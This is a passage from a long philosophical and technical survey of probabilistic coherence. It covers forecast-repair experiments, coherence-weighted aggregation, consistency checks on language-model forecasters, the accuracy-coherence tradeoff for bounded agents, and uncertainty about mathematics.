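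The theorem guaranteed that repairing the forecasts would improve their Brier scores. Predd and colleagues therefore also measured how well the forecasts separated true claims from false ones, which the theorem does not cover, by subtracting the average credence in events that did not happen from the average credence in events that did. Repairing each person's forecasts raised this difference in all five sets, from 0.064 to 0.109 for share prices and from 0.129 to 0.210 for houses and pollution. Repairing the whole panel's forecasts together did better than the individual repairs on this measure only for share prices.

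These experiments suited the method because 24 of each person's 34 questions were about logical combinations of events. When a forecaster's questions are unrelated, a repair program has much less to correct.

Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor's later paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), lets experts skip questions they don't feel able to answer. Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson's *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) also gives more weight to forecasters who seem more credible when adjusting the forecasts to make them coherent. One sign of credibility available before the outcomes are known is how coherent a forecaster's original forecasts were.

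### Giving coherent people more weight

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed two experiments that Karvetski and colleagues published in 2013. Fifty-eight psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Collins and colleagues measured incoherence by how far a student's credences in "Armstrong", "Aldrin" and "either" had to change for the first two to add up to the third. They made every student's credences coherent before weighting them, so any further improvement came from the weighting alone.

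One weighting scheme gives each person the weight e^(−βι), where ι is the straight-line distance from their credences to the nearest coherent ones, and a larger β penalizes incoherence more. Weighting by coherence cut the average absolute error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average. The largest gain came from groups of 100 and a scheme that gave most of the weight to the most coherent answers on each topic. That figure probably overstates the gain to expect, because the groups were drawn at random, with repetition, from only about 30 students. Absolute error also rewards extreme credences, and the schemes that penalized incoherence most tended to select people who were certain of their answers.

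Weighting by coherence also worked better when related statements were far apart. In one experiment students judged the four statements on a topic in a row, and in the other they judged one statement on every topic before returning to the first topic. Students who saw the related statements together could make their answers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing. When 60 questions separated the statements, the students most likely to be coherent were those who knew the answer, since anyone sure about Armstrong gives 1, 0 and 1 without thinking about probability.

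Coherence on one topic was a poor guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student by their average incoherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small in the spaced experiment and almost disappeared in the other experiment. In these experiments, coherence seems mostly to have reflected whether a student knew the answer to a particular question.

The results were different in a second task, in which 2,858 people received some of the probabilities about two species of turtle and estimated the others. Bayes' theorem was enough to find the right answers, so coherent reasoning led directly to accurate estimates. Weighting estimates by coherence cut the error by up to 38%, and a person's coherence on one type of estimate helped predict their accuracy on the other.

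Even there, weighting by coherence sometimes favored uninformative forecasters. Four participants answered 0.5 to every question, which happened to be coherent. Under the heaviest penalty for incoherence, some groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

A coherent forecaster can also be confidently wrong, because coherence constrains how credences fit together, not whether they are accurate. Suppose that Lena is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon. Her credences in "Armstrong", "Aldrin" and "either" are 0, 1 and 1, which are coherent, but her total Brier score is 2. Tom's credences in the same statements are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, which are incoherent because the first two total 0.9, but his score is only 0.17. With β at 10, Lena gets a weight of 1 and Tom about 0.56. After Tom's credences are repaired, the plain average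 of the two credences in "Armstrong" is 0.33 and the weighted average is 0.24, which is further from the truth.

### Coherence as a trait of good forecasters

Psychologists long doubted that coherent people are generally more accurate. Collins and colleagues cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s that found no consistent correlation, but argue that these were too small to detect one. The studies also let opposite errors cancel out when measuring coherence but add up when measuring inaccuracy, which would have hidden a real relationship.

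Evidence that more coherent forecasters are more accurate has since grown. *How generalizable is good judgment* reports laboratory tests of superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on coherence and other measures of judgement.

*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) reports results from three forecasting tournaments with prizes for accuracy. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about the rules of probability, such as how the chance of two events together relates to the chance of either, were also more accurate forecasters. Questionnaire scores explained more of the variation in accuracy than any other psychological or demographic measure collected.

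An earlier poster by Ho and Budescu (2020) studied 243 volunteers from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their questionnaire scores had a correlation of −0.41 with their Brier scores (negative because a lower Brier score is better). This was stronger than the correlations for numeracy and for cognitive reflection, a test of whether people check their first intuitions, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The volunteers were also an unusual group, averaging 0.88 out of 1 on the questionnaire, so the correlation might differ in the general population.

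The questionnaire measures whether people understand probability, not how incoherent their actual forecasts are. This may be why it predicts accuracy across many questions even though the moon-landing experiments found little carry-over. Someone who understands the rules of probability can use them on any forecast, while knowing about Armstrong helps with only one topic.

Ho's dissertation, *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, used the questionnaire to choose whose forecasts to combine. In both samples, averaging only the highest scorers' forecasts was the most accurate of the methods based on people's abilities. A purely statistical way of combining everyone's forecasts did better still, though the statistical methods varied more in how well they worked than the ability-based ones.

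### Consistency checks on language models

Language models can answer thousands of related questions cheaply, which makes incoherence easier to study at scale. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote ten checks, each a set of questions whose answers must obey a law of probability. One requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q.

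To score a violation, they treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker like the one described earlier, but with the logarithmic score. The largest profit that a trader could guarantee is then the degree of incoherence that this score generates. For probabilities x and y in a claim and its negation, the profit is

−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

For 0.5 and 0.6 the profit is about 0.0102, the same as the Kullback-Leibler figure above, and Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01 or more. The measure needs no normalisation, because prices move against the trader and limit the profit. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 have the same neutral/sum incoherence as 0.5 and 0.6 but allow a profit of 0.057, because the logarithmic score penalises a difference of the same size more heavily near 0 and 1.

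Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, and were about events in mid-2024 whose outcomes were already known. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the models' Brier scores. A positive number means models that did worse on the measure also tended to be less accurate.

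| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on claims and their negations | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Profit on "P and Q" questions | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Profit on conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Average profit on all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The average profit predicted accuracy only slightly better than scores on an exam unrelated to forecasting. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because more capable models do better at everything. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters. The conditional checks predicted accuracy much better, perhaps because a model cannot pass them simply by answering 50% to everything or subtracting one answer from 100 to get another.

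A similar pattern appears among newer models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 events involving a stock's return the next day, each in a separate session. Incoherence, measured by neutral/sum, ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. However, some models had training data from after the dates in question, and a model that has memorized an outcome will be both accurate and coherent about it. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also make the same model about ten times as incoherent, as measured by neutral/sum.

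FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports in its 2026 study *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that the most capable systems now rarely fail simple consistency checks. Its researchers look for a looser kind of inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These probabilities are coherent, but they imply an implausible 7-in-8 chance that such an invasion would include Austria. An AI reviewer finds such combinations and revises the forecasts, and the researchers use the average size of the revisions to measure the agent's inconsistency.

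The company applied this to nine agents on 1,430 questions. The agents used versions of Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The reviewer moved the Opus 5 agent's forecasts by 0.96 percentage points per question and the Sonnet 5 agent's by 2.04. The Opus 5 agent was also the most accurate of the nine, and the Sonnet 5 agent was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. But a reviewer that decides what is plausible is itself making forecasts, so agents that agree with a good reviewer would tend to be accurate even if consistency had no value of its own. The result is therefore weak evidence about coherence in the strict sense.

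### Making language models more consistent

If incoherence accompanies inaccuracy without causing it, removing it may not make forecasts much more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that takes a model's answer to a question, asks it related questions, adjusts the answers to the nearest coherent set, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced violations of the coherence checks used in the adjustment, but didn't reliably reduce violations of other checks or improve accuracy.

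This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an improvement only in the total score for all the related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to q and 0.6 to not-q, and q is true. Repairing these to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the total penalty from 0.61 to 0.605, but raises the penalty for q alone from 0.25 to 0.3025, so someone who asked only about q gets a worse answer. Across many questions, gains may offset such losses, but the model may answer the related questions less well, and the repair then carries their errors into the original answer.

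*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) also warns that a simple repair can make one forecast more accurate by making another less accurate. It argues that such repairs don't use the evidence and reasoning that accompany each of a language model's forecasts. Two conflicting forecasts may rest on different evidence, which can't be inferred from the numbers alone.

FutureSearch's reviewer improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, but by only 0.0003 to 0.0031, and five of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The least consistent agents tended to gain most. In the experiments with students, basketball fans and homeowners, correcting the incoherence in each person's forecasts improved scores by 0.021 to 0.061 per forecast. The smallest of those gains is nearly seven times FutureSearch's largest, though the questions in those experiments included many logical combinations.

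Training a model to forecast can also make it more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast and then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on it. The guaranteed profit a bettor could make against the model fell by 15% overall and by 75% on questions about two events together, although the model became less consistent about claims and their negations.

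## Whether bounded agents should try to reduce their incoherence

Making forecasts coherent sometimes improves them a lot and sometimes hardly at all, and it always takes time or computing power that a bounded agent could use for something else. Advising people to work on reducing their incoherence therefore needs a separate argument, beyond the evaluative claim that less incoherent credences are better.

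### Evaluation and advice

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel defends the standard by arguing that pursuing rationality is like learning a language, where every improvement brings some benefit, rather than applying for a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing. But she limits her theory to evaluating credences, as the coin case showed, and writes that there is "no direct path" from it to an ameliorative theory, which would guide people towards rationality. She considers ameliorative questions largely empirical because the answers depend on how people reason and which ways of teaching them work.

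In *Settling the Unsettled*, the philosopher Liz Jackson finds this disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers. Ethicists look for principles to guide action, which is a different task from finding out how to teach children to behave well. Jackson suggests that epistemologists could likewise look for principles to guide reasoning without doing psychology.

The two readings differ most clearly with logical truths. Two logic students consider a tautology that neither has seen before. One has credence 0.5 in it and the other, with no better grounds, has credence 1. Many people would call the first student rational and the second irrational, although only the second has the coherent credence. Staffel answers that credence 1 is the rational credence to have, but the second student does not hold it rationally. Jackson replies that this requires everyone's evidence to fully support every tautology,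 including ones they could never work out. Whoever is right about how to evaluate the students, "have credence 1 in every tautology" is useless as advice to either of them, because neither knows that the sentence is a tautology.

### Copying an ideal reasoner

It is well known that a flawed agent can do worse by acting as an ideal agent would. In an example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a professor who always puts things off is asked to review a book. An ideal professor would accept and write the review, but this professor would accept and never write it, so declining is better. In *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, Staffel (2017) asks whether non-ideal agents should form new credences as their ideal counterparts do. She concludes that credences are like actions in this respect, and that following ideal rules does not always lead to the best outcome for a flawed agent.

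Avoiding incoherence can leave a bounded agent with a less accurate credence. For example, a manager lists six possible causes of a project delay, of which at most one can occur, and has credence 0.15 in each. The company's records show that half of such projects are late, always for one of these reasons, and that the six are equally common. An ideal agent could find its credence in a delay by adding up its credences in the causes, because those would already fit the records. The manager who does the same gets 0.9. Taking 0.5 from the records and leaving the other credences unchanged gives a much better answer, even though it makes the manager incoherent.

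The incoherence is also informative. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are about 0.09 in each cause and 0.56 in a delay, all much closer to the records than the credences the manager would get by adding. So an agent may do better to form a credence separately and compare it with the others than to calculate it from credences that may be wrong.

### The problem of second best

This difficulty is an instance of the general problem of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster named in 1956. If something prevents one of the conditions for the best outcome from holding, satisfying the remaining conditions may make things worse. Likewise, obeying one more law of probability need not bring an agent's credences closer to coherence.

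Suppose that r is logically equivalent to p, and an agent has credence 0.6 in p, 0.6 in not-p, 0.4 in r and 0.6 in not-r. The credences in p and not-p total 1.2, so the agent might lower the credence in not-p to 0.4. The table compares this with three other changes.

| Credences in p, not-p, r, not-r | Absolute distance | Squared distance | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
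| Original: 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| Lower not-p: 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Lower p: 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Lower both equally: 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Nearest by squared distance: 0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.81 |

Lowering the credence in not-p makes both pairs add up to 1, but it doubles both the absolute distance and the neutral/max measure. It also makes the agent less accurate if p is false. The credence of 0.6 in not-p fitted the credences in r and not-r, and only the credence in p did not. After the change, an opponent can sell the agent $1 tickets on p and not-r for a total of $1.20, and buy $1 tickets on not-p and r from the agent for a total of 80 cents. Exactly one ticket in each pair pays out, so the opponent gains 40 cents, compared with at most 20 cents before.

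Lowering both credences equally is much safer, because the theorem about moving towards the nearest coherent credences applies to any incoherent group of credences taken by itself. If an agent moves the group straight towards the nearest coherent credences and leaves the other credences alone, the group's penalty falls in every world and the other penalties stay the same. The total score therefore improves in every world, so the degree of incoherence under the same scoring rule also falls, here from 0.03 to 0.01. So the problem of second best is an objection to fixing a violation in just any way, but not to all piecemeal repair.

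The problem is harder when the agent has evidence and can't change one of the credences. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, gives an example, citing Staffel's book. An agent's evidence is that p has a chance of 0.5, but the agent's credence in p is fixed at 0.6. The agent can still choose a credence in not-p. Choosing 0.4 would be coherent, but choosing 0.5 gives a better expected Brier score, 0.51 instead of 0.52. Credences of 0.55 in p and 0.45 in not-p would dominate 0.6 and 0.5, but the agent can't adopt them because the credence in p can't be lowered.

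Here, given the mistake about p, coherence would require an equal mistake about not-p. Staffel discusses two ways to score an agent subject to several principles. The "bundle" strategy measures the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy all of them, and the "piecemeal" strategy measures the shortfall from each principle and combines the results. She sees significant advantages in the bundle strategy. In this example, it measures distance from 0.5 and 0.5, the credences that satisfy both coherence and the evidence. The incoherent choice is closer to them, with a squared distance of 0.01 compared with 0.02 for the coherent choice. *Imperfection accuracy and structural rationality* (2024), also by Daoust, concludes that imperfect agents should not treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when they deliberate, because one of them may be the best available.

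### The cost of finding the nearest coherent credences

To follow the advice to move towards the nearest coherent credences, an agent must also be able to find them. The computer scientists George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that even testing credences for coherence, a problem known as probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete.

Checking coherence is difficult even for an agent who is certain of every statement on a list. The agent is coherent only if some possible world makes all the statements true, and deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The problem remains NP-complete when the agent can have other credences. Coherent credences in n propositions are always a weighted average of the truth values in at most n + 1 worlds. Finding those worlds and their weights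 can take a long time, but once they are found, it is quick to prove that the credences are coherent.

Finding the coherent credences nearest to an agent's own is at least as hard as testing whether the agent is coherent, because an agent is coherent exactly when the nearest coherent credences are the ones it already has.

Estimating an agent's incoherence can be as hard as measuring it exactly. If an agent is certain of every statement on a list, their absolute distance from coherence is the smallest number of statements that any world makes false. This distance is either 0 or at least 1, so an estimate that was always within 0.4 of it would show whether the agent is coherent. Dividing the distance by the length of the list doesn't help much. Johan Håstad proved that, when each statement joins three basic propositions or their negations with "or", it is NP-hard to distinguish lists that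 some world makes entirely true from lists of which every world makes at least almost an eighth false. So no known fast method can always distinguish a coherent agent from one who would have to lower their credences by an average of almost 0.125.

An agent can easily become coherent if any coherent credences will do. When all the propositions are built from independent basic ones, the agent can decide arbitrarily which basic propositions are true, work out the rest, and be certain of the result. But this is a bad method, because it discards everything the agent knew. It is harder to become coherent while staying close to the opinions one already has.

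These results concern the worst case. Repairing three or four related credences takes seconds, and good algorithms can handle many larger sets. An agent can also repair one small group at a time, as Predd and colleagues' program does, and stop at any point. So a bounded agent can become more coherent, even though it often can't feasibly work out how incoherent it still is.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theories that dismiss cognitive limits as irrelevant to norms from theories that accommodate them, either by changing the standard or by arguing that agents cannot meet it. The computational results need not change an evaluative standard, just as a chess position can be winning even if nobody can calculate the win. But an evaluator faces the same calculation as the agent, so the exact score for a large set of credences may be too hard for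 anyone to compute. Advice has to accommodate cognitive limits, because people cannot follow it if it requires calculations they cannot do.

In psychology, many Bayesian models assume that the mind uses algorithms that only approximate Bayesian calculations. *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational* (2023) argues that even very successful models of this kind would fall far short of showing that people are rational by Bayesian standards.

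### Shortcuts that create incoherence

People with limited time simplify their reasoning, for example by treating a very likely claim as true. Staffel thinks that this is what outright beliefs are for, and that the simplest ways of using them create incoherence. Suppose someone has credence 0.97 that a shop is open, 0.8 that it has bread if it is open, and 0.776 that it is open and has bread. These credences are coherent because 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.776. While planning a trip, the person treats "the shop is open" as certain but leaves the other credences unchanged. Coherence would now require a credence of 0.8 in "open and has bread", so the neutral/max measure rises from 0 to 0.024.

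Recalculating every credence each time would avoid this incoherence but defeat the purpose of simplifying. In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Staffel argues that if outright beliefs are a simplifying device, they cannot be subject to ideal coherence norms that are too complicated for people to follow. So even the leading defender of approximate coherence accepts some incoherence as reasonable for the sake of saving effort.

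### Thorstad's tradeoff between accuracy and coherence

Thorstad (2024), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that more accurate ways of reasoning are often, though not always, less coherent. His claim is about the accuracy and coherence that a method can be expected to produce over many uses, not about any single set of credences. He compares this tradeoff with the familiar one between accuracy and effort.

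One of Thorstad's examples is "take the best", a rule for judging which of two cities is larger. It checks clues such as whether a city has an airport or is a national capital, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first clue on which the cities differ. The rule is quick and often accurate, but one clue can outweigh all the others put together. Thorstad considers a version that keeps going until one city is two clues ahead. In the table, a higher number favours the larger city.

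| Clue, most reliable first | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Take-the-best ranks C largest, then B, then A, which is consistent. The new rule ranks A above B (after all five clues), B above C (after four) and C above A (after two), which cannot all be true. But if the real order from largest to smallest is A, B, C, the new rule gets two of the three comparisons right and take-the-best gets none.

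The two rules can be compared on the measures used so far by treating each judgement as a credence of 1. If the real order is A, B, C, take the best has a Brier score of 3 and a degree of incoherence of 0, while the new rule has a score of 1 and a degree of incoherence of 1/3. If the real order is C, B, A, take the best scores 0 and the new rule scores 2. Which rule is more accurate therefore depends on how often the less reliable clues together outweigh the best one. Thorstad expects the new rule to do better because, as the required lead grows, it turns into a simple count of all the clues. Researchers have found such counts about as accurate as standard statistical prediction in many settings.

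Decisions show the same pattern. A buyer who cares most about price and then about safety, but ignores price differences below $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star, compares three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The buyer prefers car A to car B and car B to car C because each is safer than the next at nearly the same price. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer prefers C to A. Always choosing the cheapest car would remove the cycle, but the buyer would then accept a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars.

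Thorstad traces the tradeoff to two sources. One is strategic variety. People need different methods for different problems, and two methods may give different answers to the same question. In his example, you buy cereal for your Aunt Edna every week. On the first trip you think hard about her tastes and choose Mighty Muesli, then rely on memory until something prompts you to reconsider. Meanwhile the boxes shrink and the price rises. When you do reconsider, you switch to Good Granola, although neither cereal has changed since the previous week. If you had applied a single quick rule every week, based on quality alone, you would never have contradicted an earlier judgement, but you would have kept buying the wrong cereal.

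The other source is cognitive complexity. A reasoner who can use a lot of information cannot use all of it every time, so they may judge similar cases using different information, as with the cars. They also have to ration effort, so they may answer the same question carefully one day and quickly the next. Thorstad cites research suggesting that other animals show less incoherence than humans, and that nobody has credibly documented incoherence in plants. This only weakly supports a tradeoff, because creatures with few opinions have few chances to contradict themselves.

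The cereal example also matters less to approximate coherence than the cities example does. The measures of incoherence apply to credences held at one time, and a shopper who drops the old judgement on adopting the new one may be coherent throughout. Thorstad replies that this is not an ordinary change of mind, because the shopper has acquired no relevant evidence since the previous week and does not think Edna's tastes have changed. The shopper's reasoning over time may be faulty, but assessing that fault requires a different measure, such as plan incoherence.

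### Whether the tradeoff conflicts with the accuracy theorems

Thorstad accepts De Bona and Staffel's theorem that moving towards the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy, but argues that it compares credences and leaves out the reasoning that produced them. Following the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, he distinguishes assessing the results of deliberation from assessing the process. Making credences more coherent requires changing the process, and past a certain point the available changes reduce accuracy overall.

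The best defence of coherence is that agents can choose the more accurate method first and repair its results afterwards. Someone who has used the two-clue rule and notices the cycle can lower all three credences from 1 to 2/3, which makes them coherent and improves the Brier score by at least 1/3 whatever the real order is. Thorstad considers a similar suggestion in a footnote. He doesn't oppose caring about coherence at later stages, but doubts that it should take complete priority over other goals even then.

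This reply limits what the tradeoff establishes. Incoherence itself does not make the judgements more accurate in any of Thorstad's examples. It is a side effect of methods that use more information or adapt better to circumstances, and removing it afterwards would be an improvement if doing so took no effort. But the repair does take effort, since the agent first has to notice the problem, and putting the same effort into a sixth clue might improve accuracy more.

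Thorstad sees three options for philosophers who want coherence to remain a requirement on bounded agents. They can say that it concerns only how attitudes fit together, not what people ought to do overall. They can insist that people ought to pursue coherence whatever they must give up for it, but then they have to explain why anyone should sacrifice accuracy and good decisions. Or they can weigh coherence against other goals, but then they have to say how much it counts. Accuracy-firsters can answer this last problem more simply, by comparing methods on expected score alone.

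### Evidence about the cost of incoherence

Arkes and colleagues argue that coherence is not a universal benchmark of rationality, partly because there is little evidence that violating it harms people. They prefer to assess judgements and decisions by how well these work in the real world. Someone who gives a probability of 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to its not causing AIDS is incoherent, but far better informed than someone who coherently gives 1% and 99%. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a view similar to the second person's, and the resulting delay in treatment led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

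They then searched the research literature for people who had lost money by being incoherent. The classic threat is the money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A keeps paying to swap the option they have for one they prefer. Among 107 articles, they found no demonstration of anyone being continually exploited this way.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. Someone might choose lottery A over lottery B but value A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell them B for $5, exchange it for the preferred A, and buy A back for $3, making $2 each round. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether such reversals cost people anything. In one, by Cherry and colleagues, traders exploited the participants repeatedly. The reversal rate began at 33%, fell by half after three rounds, and was below 5% after the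 ninth. In another, by Chu and Chu, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, exploitation cut the average cost of each reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals rarer.

These searches provide less evidence against the value of coherence than the totals suggest. Almost none of the 1,036 articles reported a test for costs, so they do not show that the costs are small. In the four that did, participants lost money until they learned to avoid the trades, which suggests that coherence has some practical value when there are opponents. The search for money pumps included the phrase "Dutch book" only in combination with words for transitivity, so it was not designed to find losses from incoherent probabilities. One reviewer pointed out that many analysts look for opportunities to exploit incoherence in financial markets. Arkes and colleagues replied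 that irrational market behaviour, such as stock returns varying with the weather, need not violate a rule of coherence.

Incoherence can also make an agent's forecasts less accurate than they could be, even if no one bets against the agent, as the repaired forecasts of students and homeowners showed. So the lack of documented exploitation weakens the betting argument as a source of everyday advice, but doesn't affect the argument from accuracy.

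Arkes and colleagues still hold that coherence matters in settings where it helps people achieve goals such as fairness or survival. This is compatible with Zynda's view that coherence is an ideal and not an absolute requirement, though it makes the value of the ideal depend on the setting.

### Agents who know that they are not ideal

Daoust raises a different problem for the idea that ideals matter because people can approximate them. To find out how rational someone's credences are, you have to compare them with those of an ideal agent who has the same evidence. For example, if you know that a fair coin landed tails, comparing your credences with those of an ideal agent who doesn't know the result won't show how rational yours are.

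But people sometimes know things that no ideal agent could know. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most participants judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Imagine that you make this mistake, then read the study and realise that you have violated a law of probability. You sensibly begin to rely on other people for questions about probability. An ideal agent cannot know that they have made such a mistake, because they have not made one. So no ideal agent has your evidence, and your new credences cannot be assessed by comparing them with the credences of an ideal agent who does.

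Daoust considers replacing the ideal counterpart with an ideal advisor, who knows your limitations but does not have them. The advisor could help you, but would probably recommend quick heuristics instead of Bayesian calculation, so the replacement does not show why Bayesian ideals matter to you. Daoust also considers limiting the approach to requirements that don't depend on evidence, such as the laws of probability. He thinks this avoids the problem but leaves most Bayesian norms without a justification.

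The measures of incoherence still work under that limit, since the nearest coherent credences are just numbers and need not be held by anyone with the same evidence. But advising an agent to adopt those credences raises a small difficulty when the agent has credences about its own credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in q, 0.6 in not-q and 1 in "my credences are incoherent". The nearest coherent credences are 0.45, 0.55 and 1. If the agent adopts them, the third proposition becomes false. If q is true, the total Brier score then rises from 0.61 to 1.605, although the theorem seemed to imply that it would fall.

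The theorem assumes that changing one's credences does not change which propositions are true, but here it does. In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie used propositions about an agent's own credences to argue that incoherence can sometimes be rational. The difficulty affects only the last step of the repair. Halfway along the path, the agent is still incoherent, so the third proposition is still true, and the score is 0.60625. An agent who completes the repair can also lower the third credence to 0, which brings the score to 0.605. Someone with thousands of other credences to repair will never reach that step, and can remain certain of their own incoherence while reducing it.

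## Uncertainty about mathematics and logical induction

An agent who has not done a calculation is uncertain about something that logic already settles. The measures of incoherence count all such uncertainty as a defect, which is not much help to a reasoner who can't finish the calculation. Two groups of researchers have looked for something better. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane accept that the uncertainty is a defect and study how the defect shrinks as the agent computes. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, replaced the all-knowing opponent with one whose computing power is limited.

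### When only one world is possible

For a claim about a digit of pi, the distance to coherence equals the distance to the truth. Under the Brier score, the degree of incoherence is therefore the score itself, which is 0.9 for a reasoner who gives credence 0.1 to each value of the sixth decimal digit. The neutral/sum measure is also 0.9, because an opponent who knows that the digit is 2 can buy a $1 ticket on 2 for 10 cents and gain 90 cents on a stake of $1. The opponent doesn't also sell the reasoner the nine losing tickets, because that would raise the gain to $1.80 but the total stakes to $10, lowering the ratio of gain to stakes to 0.18.

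If the reasoner learns that the digit is even and assigns 0.2 to each of the five even values, neutral/sum and the Brier score both fall from 0.9 to 0.8. With m equally likely candidates, both are 1 − 1/m, so they measure how much the reasoner still has to find out. Neutral/sum is a poor guide to whether the credences are coherent. If the reasoner gave 0.15 rather than 0.1 to each of the ten values, for a total of 1.5, neutral/sum would improve from 0.9 to 0.85 because the largest single error would be smaller, while the Brier score would rise to 0.925.

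Mathematical ignorance can also produce much more incoherence than other sources do. If the same reasoner has credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q, the squared distance from coherence for all twelve credences is 0.905. The reasoner can remove 0.005 of this by noticing that the credences in q and not-q sum to more than 1 and lowering each by 0.05. Removing the other 0.9 requires knowing the digit, which the reasoner cannot learn from the accuracy theorem.

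### Learning from computation while incoherent

Seidenfeld and colleagues discussed Savage's question about the cost of thinking in a 2012 paper and again in a 2019 talk, where they considered three responses.

One response is to weaken the theory so that an agent need not recognise every logical consequence. Daniel Garber and Haim Gaifman proposed versions of this, and Hacking let the agent decide which possibilities to recognise. The three statisticians object that people's actual uncertainty about mathematics need not follow the weakened rules either, and that none of the proposals explains how such an agent should make decisions. They also ask what distinction would remain between coherent and incoherent credences in Hacking's version.

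Another response borrows I. J. Good's idea of a "stooge", an assistant who knows more than the statistician and passes on only part of it. A circle of radius √2 has area 2π, and the square inside it with corners at (±1, ±1) has area 4, so a random point in the circle falls in the square with probability 4/(2π), or 2/π. The assistant draws random points and tells the statistician only how many landed in a certain region. The statistician doesn't know that the region is the square, so she treats the probability θ of a point landing there as an ordinary unknown quantity. She spreads her credence evenly over the values from 0 to 1 and updates by Bayes' rule.

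In their example, the assistant draws 10^16 points, and 0.63661977236 of them land in the square. The statistician's credence that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is then above 0.999. The assistant, who knows that θ is 2/π, can convert this into a range for pi of about 3.1415920 to 3.1415930, which makes the sixth decimal digit 2. The statistician is coherent throughout, but only because she does not know what she is estimating. Seidenfeld and colleagues see no general way for a reasoner to work out which facts an assistant should hide.

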